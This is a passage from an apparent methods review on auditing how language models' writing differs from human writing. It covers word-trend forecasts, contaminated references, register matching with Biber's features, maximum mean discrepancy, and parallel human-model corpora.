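- Without AI, each word's rate would have followed its earlier trend, apart from the size of error found when forecasting earlier years.
- Only AI processing raised the rate above that trend. Changing academic fashion, new instructions from journals and authors imitating AI did not.
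- Each abstract counts at most once for each word, which is true because of how the study counts.

The assumptions about the trend and the counting are enough to show that some share of abstracts departed from earlier usage. Attributing the departure to AI requires the other assumption, because word counts can't distinguish text written by a model from text written by a person who has picked up its style. A direct audit avoids this problem because the auditor knows who wrote the output, but any audit that uses a forecast still relies on the assumption about the trend.

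An auditor can test the trend by forecasting a year for which the answer is already known. Lee used Korean abstracts from 2018 to 2021 to forecast 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so almost none of that year's abstracts could have involved it. The largest excess for any style word was 0.7 percentage points, for the verb "to be", which appeared in 61.6% of abstracts against a forecast of 60.9%. Lee left out phrases containing section headings, one of which had an excess of 1.0 percentage point.

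Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. Lee repeated the test with other years before ChatGPT and compared the false excesses with the real ones. The table covers style words used at least 1.5 times as often as expected, and its figures are in percentage points.

| Years ahead | Largest false excess | Largest excess since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 (2023) |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 (2024) |
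| 3 | 1.8 | 10.5 (2025) |
| 4 | 2.2 | 16.1 (2026) |

The 2023 figure is no larger than the errors found before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of anything. The 2026 figure, for "suggest", is about seven times the largest of those errors. The comparison is inexact because the collection was too short to test a four-year forecast made from more than two years of earlier data, while the forecast for 2026 used five.

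Case mix can also change within a collection, as journals join or leave it. Lee kept only journals with at least five abstracts both before and after ChatGPT's release, which left 1,853 of 2,282. Weighting these journals equally changed the 2026 ratios of the rising words by less than 11%.

The same test works in a direct audit. The auditor compares human text from 2022 with the reference as if a model had written it, and any "distortion" found is a false alarm.

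### Tracing "delve"

Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words whose use had risen sharply between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until 50 were left. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. One of these, "delves", had risen in PubMed from 0.21 to 14.4 occurrences per million words. Testing ChatGPT directly was worthwhile because "mash" had become ten times as common in published abstracts, although ChatGPT was not known to overuse it.

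Juzek and Ward then asked why ChatGPT favored these words. Its training data is not public, so they checked corpora that might resemble it and reported that the words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's writing. This is true of most of the 21 words, but four ("boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing") were more common in the news collection or in preprint abstracts, so the training data remains a possible explanation for those four.

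They suspected human feedback, a stage of training in which people choose between answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Llama 2's chat version, which had gone through this stage, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, while the base version predicted both about equally well. This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of particular words. In an inconclusive experiment, raters in India showed no overall preference for abstracts containing the words and tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI.

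Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a newer Llama model. They had its base and instruction-tuned versions continue the same abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, and the base version 4 times. They then recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts with different numbers of such words. Raters chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time.

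A preference that small could still influence a language model after many comparisons, and the paper reports it as statistically significant. But the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The paper also fits a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. This model gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is within the usual margin of error. Human feedback is a plausible source of the overuse, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is the cause. The two versions of Llama also differ in other parts of their training, including instruction tuning and safety training.

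### When the human reference contains AI text

If 89% of biomedical papers showed AI-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025, an auditor can't treat recent papers as a sample of unaided human writing. Using them as the reference usually makes a model's writing seem closer to human writing than it is. If a share c of the reference is AI-assisted and uses a word at the same rate as the audited model, the measured gap in that word's frequency is (1 − c) times the true gap.

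The following figures for the word "these" are consistent with the estimate for December 2025. It appears in 33% of human abstracts and 58% of AI-assisted ones, and 68% of all abstracts are AI-assisted. With these figures, a model that uses "these" in 58% of its abstracts is 25 points above unaided human writers but only 8 points above the 50% rate for all abstracts published that month.

Contamination can also create a false difference, because text from older models changes the word frequencies in the reference. In Lee's samples, 4% of Korean abstracts from 2019 contained the verb for "emphasize", as did 4% of the full-length abstracts that gpt-5.6-luna wrote from titles. By 2025, after earlier models had made the word more common, 9% of published abstracts contained it. Compared with the 2025 abstracts, gpt-5.6-luna would appear to underuse the word, even though it uses it about as often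 as people did before ChatGPT. The model's figure is rough because it comes from only 100 abstracts.

### What cleaner references cost

The simplest remedy is to use text from before ChatGPT's release, which is plentiful and contains almost no AI-generated writing. But language and subjects change. Juzek and Ward note that nearly all of their 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so an old corpus makes a current model's overuse look larger than it is. The Korean verb for "carry out" rose from 6.0% of abstracts in 2018 to 8.8% in 2022 without AI's influence, so a 2018 reference would have been almost 3 percentage points too low by 2022.

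Extrapolation corrects for such trends if they continue. For "carry out", Lee's straight line predicts 11.7% in 2026, but the observed rate was 3.6%. That is 8.1 points below the forecast, 5.2 below the actual rate in 2022 and 2.4 below the rate in 2018. All three comparisons show a fall, but its size depends on an assumption that nobody can now check. People may also have changed how they write because of AI, by picking up its vocabulary or by avoiding words that might look like AI, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. A forecast also gives only a rate for each word, so it can't supply new human texts to read or to match with a model's outputs.

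Selecting only the least AI-contaminated recent papers changes the mix of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 28% for papers from the United Kingdom and 85% for those from South Korea, so this selection would favor British papers. The two groups already differed before ChatGPT. In 2022, 91% of British papers contained at least one word from the study's list of AI-associated words, compared with 72% of South Korean papers. Filtering with AI detectors has a similar problem because, as Lee points out, detectors are biased against people writing in English as a second language.

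An auditor can instead verify authorship, for example by paying people to write under supervision. This gives current text with a known origin, though the writers may have absorbed some AI vocabulary. That is acceptable if the auditor wants to know how people write now, but not if the auditor wants to know how they would write if AI had never existed. Supervision may also change how people write, and the cost keeps samples small. At the PubMed rate of 0.32 per million words, "delves" would appear about once in 12,500 abstracts of 250 words each, so no affordable sample could measure it. The method is practical for common words. With 400 supervised abstracts, an auditor could estimate the share containing "these" to within about 5 percentage points, enough to roughly check a forecast of 33%.

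## Matching the register

ChatGPT's biomedical abstracts seemed to overuse the word "patients" when compared with Wikipedia, but not when compared with other biomedical abstracts. An auditor can avoid many false alarms of this kind by comparing a model's output only with human text of the same register.

The situation that defines a register includes the audience, the purpose, and whether people are speaking or writing. *Genre*, a related term, usually refers to more formal properties of a document, such as the greeting that opens an email, according to *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022). *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) reports that texts by two people in the same situation are typically more alike than texts by one person in two situations. A chemist's text messages, for example, probably resemble other people's text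 messages more than they resemble the chemist's own papers.

### Describing a register by its grammar

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a study of English based on 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, which software can now count automatically. They include:

- **Nominalizations**, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "happiness". The list *feature categories* identifies them by the endings -tion, -ment, -ness and -ity.
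- **Present participial clauses**, as in "*Rubbing her eyes*, she opened the door."
- **Pied-piping**, which places a preposition before a relative pronoun, as in "the house *in which* she lived". In conversation, most people would say "the house she lived in".

Counting these features turns each text into a list of 67 frequencies. Biber noticed that some of them rise and fall together, and used these patterns to derive six dimensions along which registers differ. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its feature frequencies, each multiplied by the feature's weight on that dimension. The first dimension runs from "involved" language, such as a chat between friends, to "informational" language, such as an encyclopedia entry. Contractions have a weight of 0.90 on this dimension and nouns −0.80, so contractions raise the score and nouns lower it. The second dimension measures how narrative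 a text is, and past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns raise the score.

### Comparing within each register

A register-matched audit has four steps:

1. Define the registers before seeing any results.
2. Collect human text for each register.
3. Have the model write text for the same kinds of situation.
4. Compare the two sides within each register, and report each comparison separately.

Auditors have to define the registers before they examine the model's output, because there are many reasonable ways to divide text into registers. An auditor who already knows that a model's advice columns look strange could hide the problem by classifying them as journalism, or emphasize it by making them a separate register.

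Separate reporting matters because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) measured how often corrective phrases such as "not X, but Y" occur per 10,000 words in human writing and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude.

| Register | Human rate | Claude's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

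If speeches made up 27% of the words on both sides and informal answers the rest, both overall rates would be about 10 per 10,000. The identical mix would prevent confounding, but the overall comparison would still miss two large differences.

Boggia calls these results suggestive because neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven registers. The speeches were by Lincoln, Jefferson and their contemporaries, so the comparison matches register but not era. The software that found the phrases may also be inaccurate. When Boggia checked the results of an Italian version by hand, 82% of the phrases it found in model text were real examples, but only 17% of those it found in human text were. If the English version has the same weakness, the human rates are too high. An auditor who uses software to find a construction should therefore check its accuracy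 on both model and human text.

### Seven models in five registers

In a May 2026 study, Nieth and colleagues applied Biber's features to seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used five collections of human text, all from before ChatGPT's release. For each human text, they wrote a prompt that described its situation or content without quoting it. Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, by contrast, had given models a human passage to continue, which shows the model what style to use.

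| Register | Human text | What the prompt contained | Closest to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of everyday British speech | Details of the speakers, setting and topics | Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract | Apertus 70B |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | Apertus 70B |
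| Fiction | Stories posted on Reddit | The idea for the story | Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) |
| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary | Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) |

The researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far each model was from human writers. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) explains it as a search for a smooth function that is large on one sample and small on the other. The MMD is the difference between the function's average values on the two samples. If the samples come from the same distribution, no such function will separate them by much. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the MMD as the largest difference in averages over a specified class of functions.

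The auditor doesn't have to carry out this search, because the answer can be worked out from the similarity between pairs of texts:

MMD² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Here x₁ to x_m are the human texts and y₁ to y_n are the model's, each represented by its 67 frequencies. The first term is the average similarity between human texts, the second is the average similarity between model texts, and the last is twice the average similarity between a human text and a model text. Nieth and colleagues measure similarity with a function that can be written as

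k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two lists of frequencies. The similarity is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, controls how quickly it falls, and the researchers set it from the median distance between human texts in the register.

MMD can detect differences between distributions that have the same average. Suppose half of all human texts contain 10 nominalizations per 1,000 words and half contain 30, while every model text contains 20. Both averages are 20. After standardization, the human texts are at −1 and +1 and the model texts are all at 0. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 between human texts, 1 between model texts and 0.61 between the two groups. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, which is above zero because the model texts vary less than the human texts.

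Every model in the study was further from the human texts than two samples of human text typically are from each other. The closest model varied by register, which an overall ranking would hide. The two Qwen models were closest in conversation, fiction and news, although Apertus and the largest Llama model have at least twice as many parameters. Apertus was closest in the other two registers.

All the models used more nominalizations and present participial clauses than people did in every register, except for the Qwen models in fiction. Other differences were specific to one register, such as too much pied-piping in conversation. A simple classifier using the 67 features separated human from model texts with 88% accuracy when trained on all five registers together, and with 92% to 99% accuracy when trained on a single register. The combined classifier had more training texts, so its lower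 accuracy suggests that the signs of model writing partly depend on the register.

Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little. Four other wordings of the prompt changed the distances but not the ranking of the models, although the researchers tested these only for conversation.

Conversation was one of the hardest registers for the models, relative to the difference between human samples. But the human samples were transcribed speech, while the models had to write a conversation from a description. A person given that task would probably also write something tidier than a real transcript. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing speech with scripted dialogue, which are arguably different registers.

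### Measuring against ordinary human variation

An MMD² of 0.05 means little without a baseline. One option is how much human writing already varies. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British writing, then scored the model's continuation and the human one on Biber's six dimensions.

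The two parts of a human text can differ too. On the first dimension, the later parts scored 1.5 points lower on average, meaning that they were more informational. The benchmark therefore divides the difference between human and model by a measure of variation between consecutive human parts. For each dimension,

b = average(human continuation − model continuation) / SE(human continuation − human opening),

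where SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in an average due to sampling. If a model's continuations are 2 points away from the human ones on average and the standard error is 0.2, then b is 10. The overall score for a model is the square root of the sum of its six squared b values.

Dividing in this way puts the six dimensions on a common scale, so a shift counts for less on a dimension where human texts are unstable. However, the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With four times as many texts, the standard error in the example would fall to about 0.1 and b would rise to 20, although the model hadn't changed. The scores can therefore be used to rank models on the same texts, but are harder to compare between collections of different sizes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the human differences instead would avoid this problem.

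In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 did best, changing the style by about as much as style differed between the two parts of a human text. Most models wrote in a more informational style than the human authors and spelled out more of what they referred to. The narrative dimension shifted relatively little.

The researchers also looked at how individual genres differed between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that continues text and one tuned for chat. On the first two dimensions, the chat version differed mostly in fiction, while news and academic writing stayed about the same. An average over all genres would have made the change in fiction look smaller than it was.

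### How finely to divide

Narrower registers make for fairer comparisons, but each contains less human text. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PolyAlign*, met this problem when they trained models to match human replies in different kinds of exchange. They sorted nearly 800,000 replies into "buckets" by four properties:

- language (English or Chinese)
- number of turns (one or several)
- response family (question answering, dialogue or assistant-style replies)
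- length (up to 40 tokens, 41–120, 121–240, or more than 240, where a token is a word or piece of a word)

These properties allow 48 combinations, and 28 of them occurred in the data. The researchers evaluated a combination only if it had at least 20 human replies in the test set, which ruled out six of the 28. Those six had fewer than 500 replies in total, so excluding them removed little data. One of them had 424 replies, but only 17 were in the test set.

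Twenty replies per bucket is a low minimum. If 10 of 20 replies contain some feature, the margin of error for its true rate is about 22 percentage points either way. Even a bucket well above the minimum can distort an average. For one version of Gemma 2, the average gap between model and human replies across the Chinese buckets was 39.4, but it was 0.47 without the worst bucket, which had 37 human replies.

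The measure exaggerates such cases because it divides each gap by the spread of the human replies in the bucket. If the human replies have a spread of only 0.01 on some feature, a model that differs by 1 gets a gap of 100. Leaving out the worst bucket is a quick check for this. Not every bad score is due to one bucket, since another version of Gemma 2 scored 23.49 with its worst bucket and 23.47 without it.

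An auditor could start with broad registers and divide only those with plenty of human text. If a register is too small to divide, reporting one imprecise result for the whole register is better than reporting several that are mostly noise.

### Separating AI habits from house style

After matching the register, an auditor must still choose which human writers to use, and any single publication has its own habits. *The Economist* used several references for this reason in 2026, and John Gruber quoted its account on his blog Daring Fireball that August. The magazine gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its articles and asked them to write their own versions without consulting the web. It then compared the human and AI articles, a total of 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words.

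To avoid mistaking its own quirks for those of AI, *The Economist* also compared the AI articles with journalism from CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and with excerpts from hit novels published between 1950 and 2022. Suppose that *The Economist* uses six colons per 1,000 words, while the other outlets and the models use two. The models would seem to avoid colons if *The Economist* were the only reference, but the other outlets would show that *The Economist* uses unusually many. The novels belong to another register, so a difference between them and the AI articles may reflect only the difference between journalism and fiction. But a habit that sets the AI articles apart from all three references is unlikely to come from house style.

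Most of the models no longer showed the best-known supposed sign of AI writing, heavy use of em dashes. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest in the study. The models used fewer commas and semicolons than people and almost no parentheses. They wrote longer sentences and overused "and" more than any other word.

*The Economist* attributed the lack of punctuation partly to the longer sentences and partly to the absence of quotations from experts. The missing quotations may have more to do with the test than with the models' style. Although the texts have the same register, a reporter can interview people, whereas a model that has only a summary would have to invent most of its quotations.

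Later results support the finding on em dashes and suggest that Claude is no longer an exception. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a September study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they almost disappeared in Claude Opus 5.5, which was also released in September. Other familiar signs of AI writing had faded too. Astra used a set of these, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often.

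The shortage of commas may be specific to journalism. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific prose modified by models contained more commas than human scientific prose. The two studies also used different tasks, so register may not fully explain the difference. Both found fewer parentheses or brackets in the models' text, so that result is safer to generalize.

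### What can still differ within a register

Even within one register, a comparison can be confounded if the model and human texts have different mixes of purposes. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* treats social media as one register but notes that people use it for distinct purposes, including talking to friends and making announcements. If a model's posts are mostly announcements and the human posts are mostly talk between friends, the model could seem to underuse "I" and "me" even if it uses them as often as people do in each kind of post.

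The labels are open to dispute. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) observes that studies often use whatever labels the developers of a corpus assigned. Those labels may be much broader than the texts they describe. The "academic writing" that Nieth and colleagues used comes entirely from introductions to papers at one series of computational linguistics conferences, so a model that matches it might not match the writing in a history journal. Having two people label the same sample of texts independently can reveal unclear boundaries. Repeating the comparison with the disputed texts moved to another register shows whether their labels affect the result.

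Length and topic can differ too. Nieth and colleagues cut every text to about 400 words, which removes most of the difference in length but leaves few endings to compare. Their prompts kept the topics similar, because each one described a particular human text. An auditor who starts with outputs written for real users has no such pairing. If those users mostly want news stories about football and the human reference is mostly political reporting, the two sets of texts will match in register but still differ in vocabulary, and probably in tense and in how often they quote people.

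## Conditioning on the prompt

Texts in the same register can still differ in subject, such as football or politics. An auditor can remove these differences by conditioning the reference on the prompt. In a parallel design, the auditor takes each prompt from a human text and compares the model's response with what the person wrote from the same point.

Since both sides have the same prompts, they also have the same case mix. In the notation of the mixture formula, P(x) = Q(x), and so

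P(y) − Q(y) = Σₓ P(x) [P(y|x) − Q(y|x)].

Each term in the sum compares the model's responses with people's responses to the same prompt. If the model responded to every prompt as people do, the overall difference would be zero. The difference can also be zero when the model responds differently from people, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

### Continuing human texts

Reinhart and colleagues took roughly the first 1,000 words of each of 12,000 English texts and split them at a sentence boundary into two chunks of about 500 words. Six models continued the first chunk, and the second chunk served as the human reference. The researchers told the instruction-tuned models to write exactly 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, but gave the base models only the first chunk.

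The researchers did this with two collections. The first, the Corpus of Contemporary American English, omits ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons, which leaves broken sentences. To avoid this problem, they built the second, the Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E), from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They kept only the 8,290 texts for which all six models gave usable continuations, and this filtering can bias a comparison. *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025) describes a public version, so auditors can try newer models on the same openings.

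For each chunk, the researchers counted Biber's features and compared models with people using paired tests. Suppose a novelist uses 6 present participial clauses per 1,000 words and the model continuing the novel uses 9, while a scientist uses 1 and the model continuing the paper uses 4. The rates vary widely between documents, but the model's excess is 3 in both. A paired test looks only at these differences:

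t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the average difference over n documents and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The variation between novels and papers drops out, so the auditor can detect a smaller excess with the same number of texts.

GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used passives that don't mention who acted, such as "the model was fitted", about half as often. The instruction-tuned models used nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates for these features, which suggests that later training moved the models away from human style. But the base and tuned models also received different prompts, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

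Matching people on each feature separately is easier than matching how the features occur together. A classifier that added up the evidence from each feature distinguished the Llama base models from people with only about 75% accuracy. Classifiers that also used combinations of features typically reached 93% to 98% across the models.

The parallel design also helps readers identify words that are out of place. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie", "palpable" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did. Such words might suit a novel, but the models also used them in other kinds of text. A reader can compare a model's continuation of a news report with the reporter's own and see that the word didn't fit the situation.

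A large ratio can still come from very few texts. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times. Counting the texts that contain a word, as Kobak and colleagues did, prevents this.

Reinhart and colleagues published the study in a journal in February 2025, but all six models date from 2024, and current models may not write the same way.

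### Regenerating and revising texts

Designs differ in how much of the human text the model receives. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave Llama and Mistral models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news articles. For questions from the forum Explain Like I'm Five, they gave the models only the title. They then compared the regenerated collections as a whole with the original collections, without pairing each text with its original.

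They measured reading level and four aspects of sentence structure in each of the three collections. Llama's texts varied less than the human ones in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Llama's averages were higher in some cases and lower in others, so an audit of averages alone would have missed the reduced variation, which was the most consistent result.

Length could explain part of the narrowing in reading level. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles were almost twice as long as the originals, and chance affects a longer article's score less because the score averages over more sentences. But length can't explain the forum result, because Llama's answers there were much shorter than the human ones and their reading levels still varied less.

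Ju and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it often appears in training data. That suits a test of whether a model can reproduce text it was trained on. For other questions it is a weakness, because a model that had memorized an article could output the human ending and appear to write exactly like a person. Milička and colleagues checked their models' continuations for memorized text and found no exact copies.

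When the prompt gives very little context, the comparison starts to resemble a register-matched one. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), models received only the first sentence and genre of a human work, then wrote four chapters. The human works are old enough to be in the public domain, but one sentence may not reveal their age. If the model writes a modern story, some of the difference between its text and the human work will be due to the period.

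Revision provides much more context. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses a data set of essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku. The table shows how the frequency of each kind of word changed from the first draft.

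| | Students | Models asked for a general revision | Models asked for minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically less than 5% either way | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically less than 5% either way | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

Everybody started from the same drafts, so the topic and the students' original style can't explain the contrast. Even the minimal edits shifted these frequencies more than the students' own changes did, although the students were free to edit more heavily.

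But the students were revising their own work, and may have been attached to their sentences or reluctant to spend much time on them. A professional editor working on a stranger's essay might change more. An auditor of a commercial editing tool would probably want editors as the reference, but students are a better reference for checking whether the tool revises essays as their writers would have. The essays also cover only one topic.

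### What one human reply per prompt cannot show

Suppose an auditor has 100 yes-or-no prompts, and people split evenly on each one. A model always answers yes to 50 of the prompts and always answers no to the other 50. Across all prompts, people and the model both answer yes half the time, so the total variation distance between the pooled distributions is 0. On each individual prompt, the model answers yes either 100% or 0% of the time, so its distance from the even human split is 0.5.

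If the auditor has one human reply and one model reply per prompt, the expected results are:

| | Human says yes | Human says no |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 25 | 25 |
| Model says no | 25 | 25 |

A model that answered every prompt by tossing a fair coin would match people perfectly and have the same expected table. The auditor therefore can't use these pairs to distinguish a model that reproduces human variation from one that doesn't.

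If the auditor samples the model many times per prompt but has only one human reply to each, they can discover that the model never varies, but not whether people do. The model's answers would match the human replies half the time if people were evenly split on every prompt, but also if everyone agreed on every prompt and the model were wrong on half of them.

A second human reply to each prompt separates these cases. Two people would disagree on about half the prompts if opinion were evenly split, and on none if it were unanimous. Two replies per prompt, over enough prompts, can therefore show how much people vary on average, but describing the distribution for any one prompt takes many more.

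The HAP-E corpus has one human continuation per opening. It is good evidence that GPT-4o uses too many participial clauses on average, but it can't show whether ten GPT-4o continuations of one opening would be more alike than ten human ones. The narrowing that Ju and colleagues found is also between articles, not between versions of the same article.

### Collecting many replies

Short replies are the easiest to collect. The Provo Corpus has 55 English passages of about 50 words each. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, an average of 40 people read the text so far and guessed the next word. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) measured the total variation distance between these guesses and several models' predictions, averaged over the contexts.

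| Compared with people's guesses | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people's guesses | 0.42 |
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, 40 separate requests | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, one request for 40 options | 0.82 |

The first row is a human–human floor, the difference between two samples of human replies. Without it, GPT-2's distance of 0.64 would look like almost total failure. To calculate the floor, Ilia and Aziz split the replies for each context into two groups, which leaves only about 20 in each. Groups this small differ by chance. Even on a yes-or-no question with evenly split opinion, they would be 0.13 apart on average. Larger groups would have given a lower floor, so the models probably exceed human variation by more than the table shows.

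GPT-2 did worst where people disagreed most. To see how serious its errors were, the researchers replaced some of its predictions with human ones, and had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between two groups of people. GPT-2 did no better after further training on some of the original passages, so unfamiliar text was not the main problem.

Ilia and Aziz suggest that models fail to reproduce this variation because their training data usually contains only one continuation of each context. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this idea by training models on part of the Provo Corpus, using many human continuations of each context. On unseen passages, an instruction-tuned Mistral model improved from 0.81 to 0.50, close to that study's human–human floor of 0.44. Training on only the original continuation barely helped.

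The explanation is only partly convincing, because training on just the most common human reply brought the distance down to 0.56. About 80% of the improvement came without showing the model any variation within a context. The model may mostly have learned what kind of word people type in this task. Training on all the replies also made the model worse at factual questions with one right answer.

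Forty replies still give only a coarse estimate of a distribution. If 1% of people would continue a sentence with a certain word, there is a 67% chance that none of 40 respondents will give it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses a different collection, with at least 100 replies to each of 3,085 sentence openings. With 100 replies, the chance of missing the word is still 37%. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, present evidence that this low resolution helps explain why models' probabilities predict reading effort better than human guesses do. An auditor shouldn't count a model's word as an error merely because no respondent gave it.

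Longer replies almost never repeat exactly, so counting identical ones is useless. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much two replies to the same prompt differ in words, grammar or meaning, using pairs of human replies, pairs of model replies, and pairs with one of each. Comparing the human pairs with the model pairs shows whether the model varies too much or too little on that prompt. The mixed pairs help detect a model that varies by the right amount but writes about the wrong things.

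On four data sets with at least five human replies per prompt, the models, which are now old, varied more than people in storytelling and dialogue, and less in translation and text simplification.

How people produce their replies also affects the reference. In the dialogue data, the same person often wrote several replies to one conversation and could deliberately make them different. The stories came from a Reddit forum where writers could read one another's work, which may have made the stories more alike. Giulianelli and colleagues mention both possibilities. It is safer to collect replies from separate people who can't see each other's.

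### How much of the human range a model reaches

A model's output can vary a great deal and still leave out much of what people write. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this with a statistic called coverage. They used software to turn each text into a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Coverage is the share of human texts that have at least one model text within a fixed distance.

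Their illustration uses four human suggestions for what to do with a rope: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, create a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model that outputs "lasso cattle" and "create a swing" has a coverage of 3/4. It covers the first three suggestions because its cattle answer is close to two of them and its swing answer matches the third.

They then applied the method to Harry Potter fan fiction. The reference was 2,000 human passages of 200 to 250 words from Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction website. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 2,000 stories at two temperatures. The models' average coverage was 0.467, compared with 0.885 for another 2,000 human passages.

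About 97% of the model stories lay within the fixed distance of some human passage, compared with 90% of the other human passages. The stories were individually typical, but together they covered less of the human range. The human passages that the best-performing model missed were less likely to name a character from the books (60% did, compared with 89% of those it covered) and more likely to contain sentence fragments.

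The size of the gap depends on the fixed distance. The models' coverage was about 36% of the human figure at the tightest setting and 82% at the loosest. Their average coverage was lower than the human average at every setting, so the finding that models cover less is much more secure than any estimate of how much less.

Coverage also implies only loose similarity. Two people and two language models compared covered human passages with the nearest model story and, on average, rated the events as clearly similar 32% of the time. They gave that rating 42% of the time when comparing human passages with their nearest human neighbors.

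The main weakness is that the models and the human writers didn't have the same prompt, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The model stories all came from the same short request for a Harry Potter story, while the human writers chose their own ideas and wrote for other fans. This makes the reference closer to a register-matched one, and some of the humans' greater range may come from starting with 2,000 different ideas. An auditor could test this by giving 2,000 people the models' one-line request, or by giving the model the premise of each human story.

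### What counts as the same prompt

A parallel design controls the case mix by fixing it, but the fixed mix may be far from real use. Few people send a chatbot the first half of a newspaper article and ask for the rest. Gupta and colleagues classified about half of the fiction requests in their logs as fan fiction and more than a quarter as sexually explicit. Users often specified the characters, their personalities and their relationships. Results from prompts that use the openings of old novels may not carry over to such requests.

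Some evidence suggests that they don't always carry over. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from paper titles, accuracy fell sharply. Classifiers trained on the Llama base models did no better than chance. The abstracts differed from the training texts in model, task and register, so we can't tell from this test which difference lowered accuracy.

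An auditor could instead take real requests and pay people to answer them. The prompts would then match actual use, but a paid writer might put less effort into a stranger's fan-fiction request than a fan would.

A model given the same opening as a human writer still has less information than the writer had. A reporter halfway through an article has notes and quotations, and a scientist has results. A model given only the first 500 words must invent such details or avoid them, so a vague continuation may be due to missing information as much as to style. Supplying the facts in the prompt would help separate these explanations, but it would also make the prompt less like the human opening.

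The instruction is also part of the condition, so a result describes the model together with its instruction. Milička and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction to continue the text and with the long one that OpenAI used to set up ChatGPT. With the long instruction, the model's style was closer to that of several GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short one.

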